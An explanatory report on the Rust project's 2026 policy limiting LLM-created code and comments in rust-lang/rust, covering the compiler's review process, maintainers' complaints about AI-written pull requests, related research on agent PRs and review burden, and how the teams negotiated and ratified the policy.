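# The Rust project's policy on AI-generated contributions to rust-lang/rust

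## What is rust-lang/rust, and how does a change get into it?

On 5 August 2026 the Rust project, which develops the Rust programming language, announced that five of its teams had adopted a policy on large language models (LLMs) in rust-lang/rust. This repository contains the Rust compiler and standard library. Contributors may use an LLM privately, for instance to ask questions about the code, but may not post comments, documentation or compiler messages that an LLM created. The policy also bans LLM-created code by default, except for trivial changes such as typo fixes. Other LLM-created code is eligible for review only under an experiment with strict conditions.

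An LLM is an AI system trained on a very large amount of text to produce text, including code, in response to requests. A coding agent is an LLM connected to tools that let it read a project's files, edit them, run the tests and submit the result, sometimes without human supervision.

Nelson (2026), who wrote the policy, announced it in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*. Nelson noted that the Rust project as a whole has taken no official position on LLMs and that the rules apply only to some of its teams and code.

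### What the repository holds

A compiler translates the text programmers write in Rust into instructions a processor can run. The language competes with C and C++ for work where speed and memory use matter, such as the critical services and embedded devices mentioned on the front page of the Rust Project's *rust-lang/rust* repository.

The compiler, called rustc, is the largest piece of the repository. The repository also contains the standard library, which provides ready-made code for lists, text, files and so on; rustdoc, which turns the comments in a program's source into browsable reference pages; and the build system. The build system is called bootstrap because rustc is written in Rust, so its developers need an existing Rust compiler to build the next one. The five teams that ratified the policy match these divisions fairly closely. The Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy* lists the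 teams as compiler, libs (the standard library), types (the rules by which the compiler works out what kind of value each expression has), rustdoc and bootstrap. The policy does not cover code in the repository that comes from projects maintained elsewhere.

Every Rust program depends on code in rust-lang/rust, as It's FOSS's *AI Can No Longer Rampage Through Rust's Code Repo* points out, and two releases from autumn 2026 illustrate how widely a small mistake can affect users. The Rust Blog's *Announcing Rust 1.99.1* (2026) describes an optimisation in LLVM, the library that rustc uses to generate machine code. The optimisation had put calls to a function named `wcslen` into the precompiled standard library, but some platforms have no such function. On UEFI, the firmware environment that starts up a PC, this broke every project that used the standard library. The Rust Blog's *Announcing Rust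 1.100.1* (2026) describes a change to an unfinished variant of `Iterator`, the standard interface for stepping through a collection. Ordinary programs cannot use that variant, but the change stopped the compiler from recognising some types that correctly implemented the normal `Iterator`.

### From bug report to release

A user who runs into such a bug opens an issue, an entry in the repository's public tracker on the hosting site GitHub. Anyone may then attempt a fix by copying the repository, editing the copy and opening a pull request (PR), a proposal to merge the edits into the main version of the code. If the PR's description contains a phrase such as "closes #123", GitHub closes issue 123 when the PR merges.

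According to *PR lifecycle*, a chapter of the Rust Project's Rust Compiler Development Guide (the dev guide), automated tests start as soon as the PR is open and run again each time the author updates it. They build the compiler with the change applied, run its test suite and check the formatting. In *Rust compiler merge process*, Gomez, the leader of the rustdoc team, writes that this first round runs most of the tests but only on 64-bit Linux, and that the full run on all platforms happens just before the merge.

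Meanwhile a bot assigns a reviewer, a project member who examines the change and decides whether it can go in. Besides catching mistakes, the reviewer has to make decisions, and Nelson says many of these are about whether the approach is right or whether the change is a good idea at all. The reviewer may ask for alterations, and the PR then passes back and forth, with a label showing whose turn it is. If a fix might break existing programs, the reviewer can also request a "crater run", in which the modified compiler tries to build every package on crates.io, Rust's public package registry. This covers far more code than any test suite the developers could write themselves, though it mainly catches programs that stop compiling.

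This process can take a while. According to the Rust Project's guide, reviewers mostly work on rustc in their free time and are often at capacity. A triage group regularly goes through PRs that nobody has discussed for two weeks. *Announcing our first Maintainers in Residence* (Lorusso and Beránek, 2026), published on 26 August 2026, named four maintainers and two grant recipients whose work the project would fund for at least twelve months, with money from Google, AWS, OpenAI and others. But the project has hundreds of members, so most reviewing is still unpaid.

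Once satisfied, the reviewer types a short command containing `r+`, the project's shorthand for approval. The PR then joins a queue run by another bot, bors, which tests the change on every supported platform and merges it if everything passes. All merges go through bors, which can save time by testing and merging a batch of small changes together.

The fix then appears in the next nightly build, a daily version for people willing to try unfinished work. It moves next to the beta channel and then to a stable release. Stable releases come every six weeks. The Rust Blog's *Announcing Rust 1.99.0* (2026) is dated 1 October, and its *Announcing Rust 1.100.0* (2026) is dated 12 November. A change normally spends one full cycle in beta, so most users receive it six to twelve weeks after the merge. Maintainers release urgent repairs sooner by copying them into the current version, a step called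 a backport, and publishing a point release. The `Iterator` repair reached users that way, fifteen days after the faulty version.

### Soundness and diagnostics

Many bugs in rustc are a nuisance, such as those that stop a valid program from compiling or make a build take too long. Soundness bugs are worse because they undermine the main reason people choose Rust.

A C program can keep using a piece of memory after freeing it. By then the memory may hold something else, so the program reads nonsense or overwrites data that another part of it is using. Attackers have long exploited such errors. Rust's compiler checks for them and refuses to build a program that could contain them. Programmers can bypass some of the checks by marking a passage `unsafe`, but they are then responsible for avoiding errors in that passage. All other code is safe code. Soundness is the guarantee that safe code accepted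 by the compiler cannot cause undefined behaviour, an error after which the language places no limit on what the program does. Memory corruption is the standard example.

Here is a fragment that the compiler has to reject:

```rust
let r: &mut i32;
{
    let mut n = 1;
    r = &mut n;
}
*r = 7;
```

The variable `n` exists only between the inner braces, where `r` receives its address and permission to change it. After the closing brace, `n` is gone and the program may reuse its memory, but the last line still writes a 7 to the old address. Suppose a PR to rustc introduced a small mistake in the code that tracks how long variables live, and the compiler began to accept this fragment. The programmer would have written no `unsafe` code and would see no warning. The 7 would overwrite whatever was now stored at that address, perhaps without causing harm for months.

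Soundness can also fail after the checks, when the compiler translates a correct program wrongly. The Rust Blog's *Announcing Rust 1.98.1* (2026) describes such a fault in Rust 1.98.0. Some Rust programs decide which version of a function to call only while running, and look up its address in a table that the compiler has prepared. rustc sometimes left an empty address in that table. A program that used it might crash, but because the behaviour was undefined, it could also do anything else.

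Tests are weak protection against soundness bugs, because a test checks that particular programs compile or fail as they should, whereas soundness is a claim about every safe program anyone could write. *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026) describes a report of 13 October 2026 showing that rustc accepted safe code that could read freed memory. The project dated the flaw back eleven years and judged that exploiting it takes deliberately hostile code. In December, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published another such bug, which its model Claude had found while trying to prove safe Rust correct. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a five-line safe program was enough to read freed memory, and that the bug had been in the compiler for more than seven years. Both bugs survived years of the review and testing described above.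 They are the background to the experiment's condition that LLM-created code be "non-critical", meaning very unlikely to damage soundness.

When rustc rejects the fragment above, it reports that `n` does not live long enough. It also points to the line where `r` takes the address, the brace where `n` disappears, and the later line that still depends on it. Such messages, along with warnings and hints about possible fixes, are the compiler's diagnostics. Each consists of the logic that decides when to show it and where to point, and the wording that the programmer reads. The policy treats the wording as documentation, so a person has to write it.

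### Who decides

A single reviewer can approve a bug fix, but a rule about how everyone works needs wider agreement, and Rust has no single leader who can issue one. Its members belong to teams, and each team makes the decisions in its area. The charter in the Rust Project's *Leadership Council* lists seven top-level teams: compiler, dev tools, infrastructure, language, library, moderation and the "launching pad", a temporary home for groups that fit nowhere else. Every other team belongs under at least one of these.

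Each top-level team sends one representative to the leadership council, which handles matters concerning the whole project. The council replaced an earlier core team in June 2023 (*Introducing the Rust Leadership Council*, Rust Blog, 2023). Under its charter, the council is to delegate work wherever possible and almost never decide against a team's wishes. Members decide by asking whether anyone objects to a proposal rather than whether everyone agrees with it. With seven representatives, a proposal passes if at least five have reviewed it and consented, nobody maintains an objection, and ten days have passed for feedback. A policy binding on all teams would have to go through the council and a round of public consultation, whereas a team can write rules for its own work without either. This partly explains why the LLM policy covers one repository.

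The Rust Blog's *Program management update* (2026), covering June, reports that the council has considered delegating power over the whole project's LLM policy to a smaller committee of four or five people.

The moderation team upholds the code of conduct and handles disputes between people. It is a top-level team with unusual protection, since the council cannot abolish it or change its responsibilities without its agreement. Reports of suspected breaches of the LLM policy go to this team.

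For technical and procedural decisions, teams choose between proposals of different weight. The Rust Project's *Proposals, Approvals and Stabilization* sets out the compiler team's version:

| Proposal | What it is | When the team uses it | How it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull request | A change to rust-lang/rust | Most proposals that come with a small piece of code | One reviewer's `r+`, or a final comment period |
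| Major change proposal (MCP) | An issue in the compiler team's own repository | Medium-weight proposals, such as a large internal reorganisation | A second from one team member, or a final comment period |
| Request for comments (RFC) | A document submitted as a pull request to a separate repository, rust-lang/rfcs | Significant changes | A final comment period only |

A final comment period (FCP) is the most demanding of these routes. A team member starts the process, and the team's designated reviewers must sign off before the final ten-day wait begins, so most of the work comes before the period itself. A member who sees a problem can register a formal concern, which blocks the decision until someone resolves the concern.

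The MCP exists because that process is cumbersome for routine matters. The Rust Project's *RFC 2904* introduced it for notable changes to the compiler, meaning those that alter a component's architecture, affect many people, or add something small but visible, such as a new command-line option. A team member other than the proposer has to support the idea, which is then accepted if nobody raises a concern within ten days. The team can skip the wait if the change is easy to reverse. A reviewer who never responds can hold up a proposal under an FCP, but in effect lets it through under an MCP.

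Formal steps take place on GitHub, where bots can count them. Much of the debate happens on Zulip, the project's chat service, which sorts conversations into channels and topics. A bot opens a Zulip topic for every new MCP, and the compiler team asks people to hold the technical discussion there. If participants disagree about whether someone has answered a concern, the compiler team's leads decide.

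The compiler team uses the same procedures to set its own rules. An MCP is enough for a small matter, such as whether tracking issues should host discussion. Larger policies, such as how the team is structured or who may join it, require an RFC and a full FCP.

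## What problems did AI-written contributions cause, and does research bear the complaints out?

Nelson gives three reasons for writing the policy. A polished PR used to be good evidence that its author had worked hard and understood the code, but with LLMs it no longer is. Rust already had more people who wanted to write code than people willing to review it, and LLMs make code quicker to write. Some authors also answer a reviewer's questions by pasting them into an LLM and posting its reply on GitHub.

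### Polish and effort

A reviewer cannot see how much work went into a PR and has to guess from the result. That guess used to be fairly safe, because writing a tidy, well-tested change to rustc required learning how that part of the compiler worked, and a person who had done so could usually answer questions about it. *You can contribute if you* (2026) models review time as an investment under uncertainty. Visible effort made it plausible that a patch was worth merging, and even when the patch was weak, it suggested that a newcomer was interested enough to be worth teaching. An LLM can now produce the patch, the tests, the justification and the replies to review comments, so a reviewer can infer much less from any of them.

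Rust's reviewing habits depended on that guess. Nelson writes that reviewers hesitate to close a PR because it represents someone's hard work, let it change an existing design when the work turns up new facts, and treat it as a sign that its author wants mentoring. These habits waste a lot of time when the author has not done the work, or when an autonomous agent sent the PR and there is nobody to mentor.

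The maintainer lcnr made the same point in February 2026, in comments that the project gathered from its members and nikomatsakis summarised in *Diverse perspectives on AI from Rust contributors and maintainers*. lcnr wrote that LLMs break nearly all the ways the project detects effort, so it directs review and mentoring to the wrong places. While trying out an LLM in a code editor, lcnr also accepted some of its plausible suggested comments without realising that they were wrong.

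Reviewers also read a PR for signs of what its author has misunderstood. Boxy, another Rust contributor, noted that a generated description can suggest a specific misunderstanding that the author does not have. A generated description can also hide a real misunderstanding. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a mentor of open-source newcomers who used to see a contributor's confusion in the patch itself and finds that LLMs now hide it.

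### Too few reviewers

Nelson's second complaint would hold even if LLMs wrote excellent code, because a reviewer still has to decide whether a correct patch is a good idea. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes correctness from "reviewability". A correct change can still be hard to review if the author gives no reasons for it, offers no evidence of testing, or will not be around to maintain it. The reviewer has to make up for what is missing.

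Contributors benefit from submitting quick PRs, but the burden of handling them falls on reviewers. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) cites earlier work that calls this a tragedy of the commons, in which people use up a shared resource because each gains from using it.

In the February comments, scottmcm called the lack of review capacity the greatest threat to the project, complained of too many PRs that "fix" something without solving it, and said most of these seemed to come from AI. But scottmcm also praised AI tools for finding things in the compiler's code. Jieyou Xu, a moderation team member, wrote that fully AI-generated contributions had become a real drain on reviewers and moderators, especially since agent software such as OpenClaw arrived.

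Nelson puts the backlog at 1,281 open PRs in early August 2026. This is weak evidence about LLMs, because Nelson gives no earlier count for comparison and does not say how many of the PRs an LLM created. Some will have been waiting for their contributors rather than for a reviewer. Elsewhere in the announcement, Nelson mentions "dozens" of LLM PRs, without giving a period, and describes the shortage of reviewers as a long-standing problem. The count shows that Rust had little spare capacity to absorb additional PRs, but not how many additional PRs there were.

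### Relayed answers and unusable bug reports

If a reviewer asks why a PR computes the same value twice, an author who understands the code might reply that the value can change in between, or admit to an oversight. Either answer settles the question, and the reviewer also learns whether the author could maintain the code later. An author who forwards the question to an LLM may return with a confident justification for something nobody chose deliberately. The reviewer then has to check the justification as well as the code, and has learnt nothing about the author. Nelson adds that reviewers who wanted an LLM's opinion could have asked for it themselves. Nelson also thinks the practice breaks trust, because reviewers begin to wonder whether the author cares or whether there is a person there at all.

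Jieyou Xu called such exchanges the main thing pushing them towards burnout. kobzol, who uses a coding agent for tedious jobs, also complained about people who communicate through an "LLM proxy".

The same problem affects bug reports. Maintainers need the exact steps to reproduce a fault. Xu described generated reports that are very long but omit those steps, and that sometimes add a mistaken analysis, which someone still has to read in case part of it is useful. Xu would prefer a report in broken English or in the writer's native language, and suggested banning AI-assisted tools for bug reports altogether.

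Jubilee Young cited issue rust#151868 as an example. The report relied on Bazel, a build tool that Rust does not directly support, and left out the inputs that Bazel needs. Instead, the reporter included an LLM's analysis of the compiler's build output, which was too condensed for Young to reconstruct the problem. The report also notified people who had nothing to do with it. When Young pointed out what was missing, the reporter became hostile. Young found that defensiveness typical of LLM-driven issues and PRs, where simple questions often get evasive answers.

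These are individual accounts, and none includes a count. But they don't come only from people who dislike AI. nikomatsakis, who would like Rust to embrace it, lists the strain on reviewers and moderators among the points everyone agreed on.

### The earlier stopgaps

The compiler team had tried to deal with this a year before the policy. By mid-July 2025, Jieyou Xu had opened a major change proposal, compiler-team#893, titled "Empower reviewers to reject burdensome PRs". The Rust compiler team's *Proposal* cites frequent AI-generated contributions as its motive, but acknowledges that people sometimes write burdensome PRs without AI. Its warning signs are needlessly long descriptions or replies, code that is plainly wrong or unrelated to its stated purpose, and a clear misunderstanding of what the existing or new code does. Contributors may be unsure of a change as long as they say so.

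Under the Rust compiler team's draft, a reviewer can close such a PR, cut down its description, or ask the author to rework it. The rule was mainly meant to spare reviewers from arguing about the decision after they close a PR.

Members shaped the text by registering concerns. One asked that the wording not discourage people from using AI tools as an aid, and another asked the team to drop a requirement to disclose AI use. The draft does not require disclosure and judges a PR by its qualities, regardless of how it was produced. That made the rule easier to accept, but it left out the case that troubles Nelson most, in which the contributor cannot explain any of the code but the PR is concise, coherent and well tested, so it shows none of the warning signs.

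The moderation team's spam policy covered the crudest cases. Rust's RFC 3959 (2026), a later proposal for strict project-wide rules, describes a stopgap in rust-lang/rust under which moderators swiftly reject "slop" and ban repeat offenders. The RFC uses "slop" to mean LLM changes submitted with minimal human intervention. A participant in the review thread on RFC 3936, another proposed contribution policy, said these stopgaps had met with very little disagreement.

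The two existing rules did not work well enough, in Nelson's account. Enforcement was inconsistent, and in practice anything was allowed unless it was obviously horrible. Some newcomers chose a risky optimisation deep inside the compiler as their first PR. Others offered `git diff --check` as verification, but that command looks for stray spaces and leftover merge markers and does not run the code. Both rules were on GitHub, so Nelson slightly overstates the problem in writing that the project had not published them anywhere. However, one was an issue in the compiler team's repository and the other a file in the moderation team's. A first-time contributor would have had little reason to look in either place, and might see a PR closed without understanding why.

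### What happens to AI-written pull requests

Raskin and colleagues did the research closest to the moderators' experience. To find PRs that maintainers had marked as slop, they searched PR titles and labels in 10,000 popular, mature GitHub projects for terms such as "slop" or "ai spam", then removed false matches by hand. This left 1,786 PRs in 76 projects. Contributors opened 62 of them in January 2026, 342 in May and 335 in July, the last month covered. Maintainers merged eleven, or 0.6%. Half of the PRs closed without merging were closed within about six and a half hours.

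The real number of unwanted PRs must be higher, because many projects do not label them. How fast the number grew is less certain, because two projects, Hugging Face's `transformers` and the Python library `click`, supplied 42% of the sample, and maintainers may have used the word "slop" more often as it became fashionable. Some of the PRs may not be AI-written, since for 117 of them the only reason the maintainer gave was that the PR looked like AI.

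About two thirds of these PRs linked to an existing issue, as a careful contributor's would, and only 13.9% initially disclosed AI use. So some of the work that maintainers rejected did show outward signs of diligence. But this is a poor test of Nelson's first complaint, because the sample includes only PRs that maintainers caught. A PR that took up a reviewer's weekend before the author's ignorance became clear may never have received the label.

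Most other studies draw on AIDev, a collection of PRs by five coding agents. *VeeReview* (2026) gives its size as 932,791 PRs in 116,211 repositories. These studies' results look much better for the agents. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that maintainers had merged 6,774 (61%) of the 11,048 closed PRs it studied from projects with at least 500 stars, GitHub's rough measure of popularity.

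*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises an early AIDev comparison in which popular projects accepted agents' PRs less often than people's. It also cites a comparison in which Claude Code PRs fared worse than human PRs by the same authors in the same projects. Inexperienced authors cannot explain that second gap, but a difference in tasks might, because people may give agents different work from what they do themselves.

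The merge rates of 61% and 0.6% are compatible because the samples are so different. Raskin and colleagues started from PRs that had annoyed someone, while AIDev includes much routine work by people who use agents regularly. Its subset from more popular projects holds 33,596 PRs from 1,797 developers, or about nineteen each, according to *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026). The dataset does not separate agents that acted alone from agents that a person directed. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), a project's own maintainers can assign an issue to GitHub's Copilot, which then opens the PR, whereas Rust's complaints are mostly about contributions from strangers.

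AIDev also identifies agents by their bot accounts, labels and commit records, so it misses LLM-generated code that someone pastes into an ordinary PR under their own name. Those are the PRs whose polish might mislead a reviewer.

The sample is also old, since *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) dates its collection to 2025. Nearly two thirds of the PRs in the popular subset came from OpenAI's Codex, and only 459 came from Claude Code. Newer models may well do better on failing tests and misunderstood instructions, but that alone would not satisfy a reviewer who did not want the change.

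### Do the authors disappear?

Nelson worries that there may be nobody on the other end of a PR. Studies of AI agents' PRs suggest that contributors seldom stop responding during review. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) attributes 2.2% of rejections to contributors who stopped responding. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) gives two abandonment rates for rejected PRs that had received human feedback, 3.8% in one passage and 10% in another. It also found that maintainers merged 28.3% of agents' PRs almost immediately, mostly small changes, and that problems began when a PR needed several rounds of revision.

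*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) classified 600 rejected agent PRs by hand. In 228 (38%), no person had meaningfully interacted with the PR, while only 13 failed because the agent could not follow a reviewer's instructions. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found no clear feedback on 67.9% of the rejected PRs in its sample.

This pattern would support Nelson's second complaint if overloaded reviewers caused it. But developers who try an agent on their own project, dislike the result and close the PR without commenting would produce the same pattern. The records do not distinguish the two cases.

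### Has the review burden grown?

Afroz and colleagues ran the broadest test of volume, covering about 1.2 million PRs in 294 widely used repositories from 2023 to 2025. They used a statistical model to project the normal weekly level from the first two years into 2025, then compared the projection with what happened. Contributors opened 6.8% more PRs than the model predicted, or about 520 extra a week. Among one-time contributors, the share of PRs that projects merged was 18% below the prediction, a fall from roughly a half to about two fifths.

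If reviewers are already working at capacity, even 6.8% more PRs would lengthen the queue or take review time from other PRs.

It is less clear that LLMs caused the increase, because the study does not identify which PRs involved AI. It treats everything unusual about 2025 as the effect of AI, and there is no unaffected group of projects to compare against. One repository, Elastic's Kibana, went from 364 PRs a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025, a rise equal to about a third of the total excess. The estimates are also hard to reconcile. The merge rate fell by 3.5% among returning contributors and by 18% among one-time contributors, yet by only 1.1% overall, less than either. The researchers modelled each series separately, so the smaller effects deserve little weight.

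In 2025, one-time contributors opened only about 25 of the 520 extra PRs a week, and their numbers grew slightly more slowly than those of returning contributors. But projects became noticeably less willing to merge PRs from one-time contributors.

More recent figures point to heavier pressure. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites GitHub's report that agents were opening more than 17 million PRs a month in June 2026. It also cites Faros AI, which sells software for analysing developers' work. Faros compared each client organisation at its lowest and highest levels of AI adoption, across 22,000 developers, and reported that the median time a PR spent in review rose by 441.5% and that PRs merged without any review rose by 31.3%. Faros has an interest in the subject, and its clients are not volunteer projects. Time in review also includes days when nobody looks at the PR.

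Rahman and colleagues surveyed reviewers, and 77.8% of the 239 respondents said they had more PRs to review since AI-authored ones became common. 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. Low-effort AI-generated PRs from newcomers were a major problem for 25.9% and a minor one for about another third. The team recruited some respondents from projects known to have received agents' PRs, and others through a wider set of projects and LinkedIn. People with strong views were probably more likely to answer. Still, the survey is the best evidence here that reviewers outside Rust share Nelson's second complaint.

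A separate question is whether a single AI-written PR takes more work to review than a human one. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. But many agent PRs receive little human attention. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites a finding that 61.4% of agent PRs have no recorded human review, though a maintainer may read a PR without leaving a comment. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared PRs within the same repositories and found that, among those with some review, humans alone had reviewed 8% of the agent PRs and 25% of the human ones. Other AI tools did much of the remaining reviewing.

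None of these studies measures how much time reviewers spend on a PR or how tiring the work is. They measure review rounds, comments and days to closure instead. A reviewer who closes a PR in six hours may have spent thirty seconds on it or most of an afternoon.

### Relayed answers

None of the research discussed here measures how often Nelson's third complaint occurs. A relayed answer appears under a person's name, so researchers who collect GitHub comments cannot easily tell it from one the person wrote. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found that 26% of human review comments on agents' PRs were instructions to an agent, against 1.6% on human PRs. Those reviewers knew they were addressing an agent and could phrase their requests accordingly, whereas Xu and kobzol object to not being told when an answer comes from an AI.

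The survey by Rahman and colleagues provides indirect support. Of the 195 people who gave a substantive answer about how communication had changed, 56 said they now looked for a human who understood the generated change and would take responsibility for it, and 54 described a shift from teaching towards blunter, more transactional review. These answers fit Nelson's claim that LLM text has damaged trust between reviewers and authors, but they do not show how often authors relay questions or whether the practice is becoming more common.

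### Speed and learning

In the February discussion, oli-obk wrote that research had repeatedly found that AI tools either slow people down overall or hinder learning, while participants believed the opposite. The summary does not name the studies, but the claim about time matches a trial by the research organisation METR.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 developers were given 246 tasks in mature projects they knew well. AI use was randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20%. This at least shows that people can be badly wrong about how much an LLM is helping them. Nelson similarly thinks that most people who submit LLM PRs sincerely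 believe they are helping.

The slowdown finding is out of date. The developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, between February and June 2025. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and more people. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, METR estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

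Both intervals include no change, and METR does not trust the averages because the developers and tasks missing from the experiment may be the ones AI helps most. METR thought developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it called its data very weak evidence for the size of the change. It published this on 24 February 2026, about three days before nikomatsakis finished the summary containing oli-obk's remark.

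Neither experiment measures reviewers' time. If AI does make authors faster, Nelson's second complaint becomes more serious, because the same reviewers would have more code to review.

The trial also has little bearing on learning. Its participants had on average five years' experience of the projects they were working on, while the worry among Rust's maintainers is about people with none. RalfJung wrote that LLMs can be great tools for experts, but that using them too much too early can keep a person from becoming one. Nicholas Nethercote pointed to a loss for other newcomers. The project marks some issues as easy so that beginners can learn by fixing them, and an issue is no longer available to them once somebody has an LLM fix it. An experiment on learning would have to follow beginners long enough to see what they can do without an LLM. Merge rates are no substitute, because a PR can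 be good enough to merge even if its author has learnt nothing from it.

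## How did Rust's teams agree on a policy?

The process took six months, from a call for members' views on 6 February 2026 to the announcement on 5 August. Members first tried to agree on rules for the whole Rust project. When that failed, Nelson drafted rules for rust-lang/rust alone, and getting approval from the teams that work there took almost four more months.

### The February collection

Members began by writing their views on AI in a shared document. Around 27 February, nikomatsakis summarised it, mostly by quoting the comments, and warned readers not to take them as the project's view, because the project did not have one. It was unclear whether many of the comments were about Rust's own repositories or about Rust programmers elsewhere.

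The summary shows which arguments people made, but not how many held each view. Some had told nikomatsakis that they were reluctant to talk on Zulip about their use of AI. Others did not want to criticise AI because their employers were pushing it.

Besides the strain on reviewers, members agreed on several other points. Nobody defended submitting work that the author could not explain, and people wanted reviewers to be able to reject poor work without a long justification. Even members who liked AI for coding disliked AI-generated prose in issues and PR descriptions, which is probably why the policy ended up stricter about comments than about code.

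Contributors disagreed about AI itself. nikomatsakis wanted Rust to embrace it as one first-class way of using the language, while Cyborus04 objected that even tolerating it would imply that its harm to people was acceptable. davidtwco, of the compiler team, suggested leaving the moral question to individuals and being firm only about the harm to the project and its maintainers. The eventual policy largely takes this approach.

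### From the whole project to one repository

On 17 April, Nelson (jyn514 on GitHub) opened the pull request that became the policy, number 1040 in rust-forge, the repository for the project's internal documentation. *Add an LLM policy for rust-lang/rust* (jyn514, 2026) recounts that by then members had exchanged more than 3,000 chat messages on the subject and spent over a month on a project-wide policy without significant progress. Most of that argument took place in a Zulip channel that only members can read.

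One of the failed proposals was Nelson's own, which would have given teams outside rust-lang/rust a lot of leeway. RFCs 3936, 3950 and 3959 proposed other rules. Nelson described the narrower pull request as cutting the project's losses, so that moderators would have some rule to apply instead of deciding case by case.

Early reactions were mixed. Jieyou Xu and davidtwco liked the draft, but nikomatsakis thought it was worse than having no policy, because it would set a precedent and discourage future contributors. On 19 April Nelson posted a tally of opinions people had expressed in private, in which only three members were unhappy, but admitted that the sample was not representative. nikomatsakis replied that such figures could be worse than having no figures, and jackh726, a member of the types team who wanted a looser policy, pointed out that the tally had left him out.

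In mid-May nikomatsakis objected that the leadership council should decide the policy, because outsiders would treat a policy for Rust's main repository as Rust's policy. kobzol answered that earlier attempts had failed because someone proposed rules for rust-lang/rust, someone else wanted them to cover the whole project, and the larger proposal stalled. nikomatsakis withdrew the objection, accepting that the teams were entitled to make the rules but not that this was the best way to do it.

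By then the thread was attracting people from outside the project. On 15 May, DeVault's blog post *Add an LLM policy for rust-lang/rust* (2026), named after the pull request, reproduced Nelson's list of topics that commenters were not to raise. The next day clarfonthey, a contributor who favours much stricter limits on LLMs, complained that several sites had shared quotes from the thread without context.

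Moderators locked the thread again on 17 May as "too heated", according to jyn514's pull request. Someone unlocked it on 23 May and locked it again the same day. Nelson reopened it on 24 May, once the RustWeek conference was over.

### How the joint decision worked

A final comment period normally involves one team. This one needed several teams to approve the same text, and members found it hard to tell how close they were. On 24 May clarfonthey posted a count, using a threshold that other members had recommended: a team has approved once all but two of its designated reviewers have signed off. jyn514's pull request shows the position that day:

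| Team | Designated reviewers | Sign-offs needed | Sign-offs on 24 May | Threshold met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types | 5 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Rustdoc | 9 | 7 | 8 | Yes |
| Compiler | 13 | 11 | 10 | No |
| Libs | 5 | 3 | 2 | No |

The teams had 23 of a possible 32 sign-offs, easily enough under majority voting, but two teams were each one short. Each team's sign-offs were counted separately, so the extra one from rustdoc could not make up for the one missing from libs. This protects small teams, since thirteen compiler reviewers cannot outvote five from libs, but it also lets three people in a small team delay everyone else by not responding.

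Two people were on both the types and compiler lists, so the decision was up to thirty people. That fits Nelson's later complaint about "nightmare" 30-person approvals. The count does not list bootstrap, the fifth ratifying team, separately, although Nelson had added its label to the pull request on the first day.

One formal concern was still open, so enough signatures alone would not have settled the matter. According to clarfonthey's later update of the count, by 12 June the compiler team had reached its threshold and rustdoc was unanimous, but libs was still one signature short.

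### The formal concerns

Manishearth, of the rustdoc team, registered a concern on 13 May about AI-generated security reports. People who find vulnerabilities may need to attach such reports to an issue, and a ban on LLM-written comments could hinder them. Manishearth soon withdrew the concern because the draft already allowed LLM text that was quoted and labelled, as long as the comment made sense without it.

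jackh726 had a more fundamental complaint. The first draft banned all LLM-created code except trivial changes, and on about 20 April he argued that this went too far. He proposed allowing such code if a reviewer had agreed to it in advance, the change was not critical, and both author and reviewer had gone through it thoroughly. Another commenter suggested adding a requirement for good tests. davidtwco also wanted room for experiments that would not affect unwilling maintainers.

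Nelson doubted that members could agree on this and at first put a version in a separate branch for discussion. By 13 May it was in the main text, but jackh726 was still not satisfied. He objected to having to notify an entire team before merging LLM-created code, which he took as a lack of trust in reviewers. He also wanted whoever agreed to the PR to review it. By 24 May the only open concern was somebody else's, so he must have been content with the text by then. The experiment therefore began as a concession to people who found the original ban too strict.

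Josh Triplett, a libs reviewer, registered the remaining concern on 17 May. The draft policy let people post LLM-created code without disclosure if they never meant to merge it, for example to run a crater test, which requires an open PR. Triplett pointed out that other people sometimes pick up abandoned draft PRs and could build on LLM code without knowing it.

Nelson thought it reasonable to expect the second developer to ask the first, much as they would check the licence on borrowed code. If nobody answered, the project would assume an LLM had written the code. jackh726 strongly opposed requiring disclosure for code that nobody was being asked to review.

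After the thread reopened, Triplett mentioned a second concern, which nobody had been able to file while the thread was locked, but did not say what it was. On 10 June Nelson reported that they had found "a path forward" and promised to write it up. Nelson's announcement does not explain how they resolved the two concerns, but it describes disclosure as compulsory for all public LLM text unless the policy exempts it. Because draft PRs are public, this seems closer to Triplett's position than the May draft was, though the policy could still exempt them.

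### What changed between drafts

Other passages changed in response to ordinary review comments:

| Earlier wording | Objection | Nelson's response |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors must type out even trivial LLM suggestions themselves | jackh726: a change is trivial or it isn't, however it gets into the file | Removed the requirement |
| Reviewers may ask for the prompts behind a contribution | jackh726: it is unclear what a reviewer would do with them | Agreed that this was no longer relevant and rewrote the passage |
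| Posting LLM-written comments leads to a formal warning, then possibly a ban (a rule Nelson added after the first draft) | Darksonn: too hostile towards a newcomer's first mistake | Stopped singling out such comments |
| Anyone who studies an LLM's solution and then writes their own must disclose it | traviscross: this is private learning, like reading a book | Allowed it without disclosure |
| The policy covers text "originally authored" by an LLM | xtqqczze: only a person can be an author | Changed the wording to "originally created" |

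clarfonthey thought the fourth of these changes undermined the policy, because an LLM's solution can influence what a person writes afterwards even if they copy none of it.

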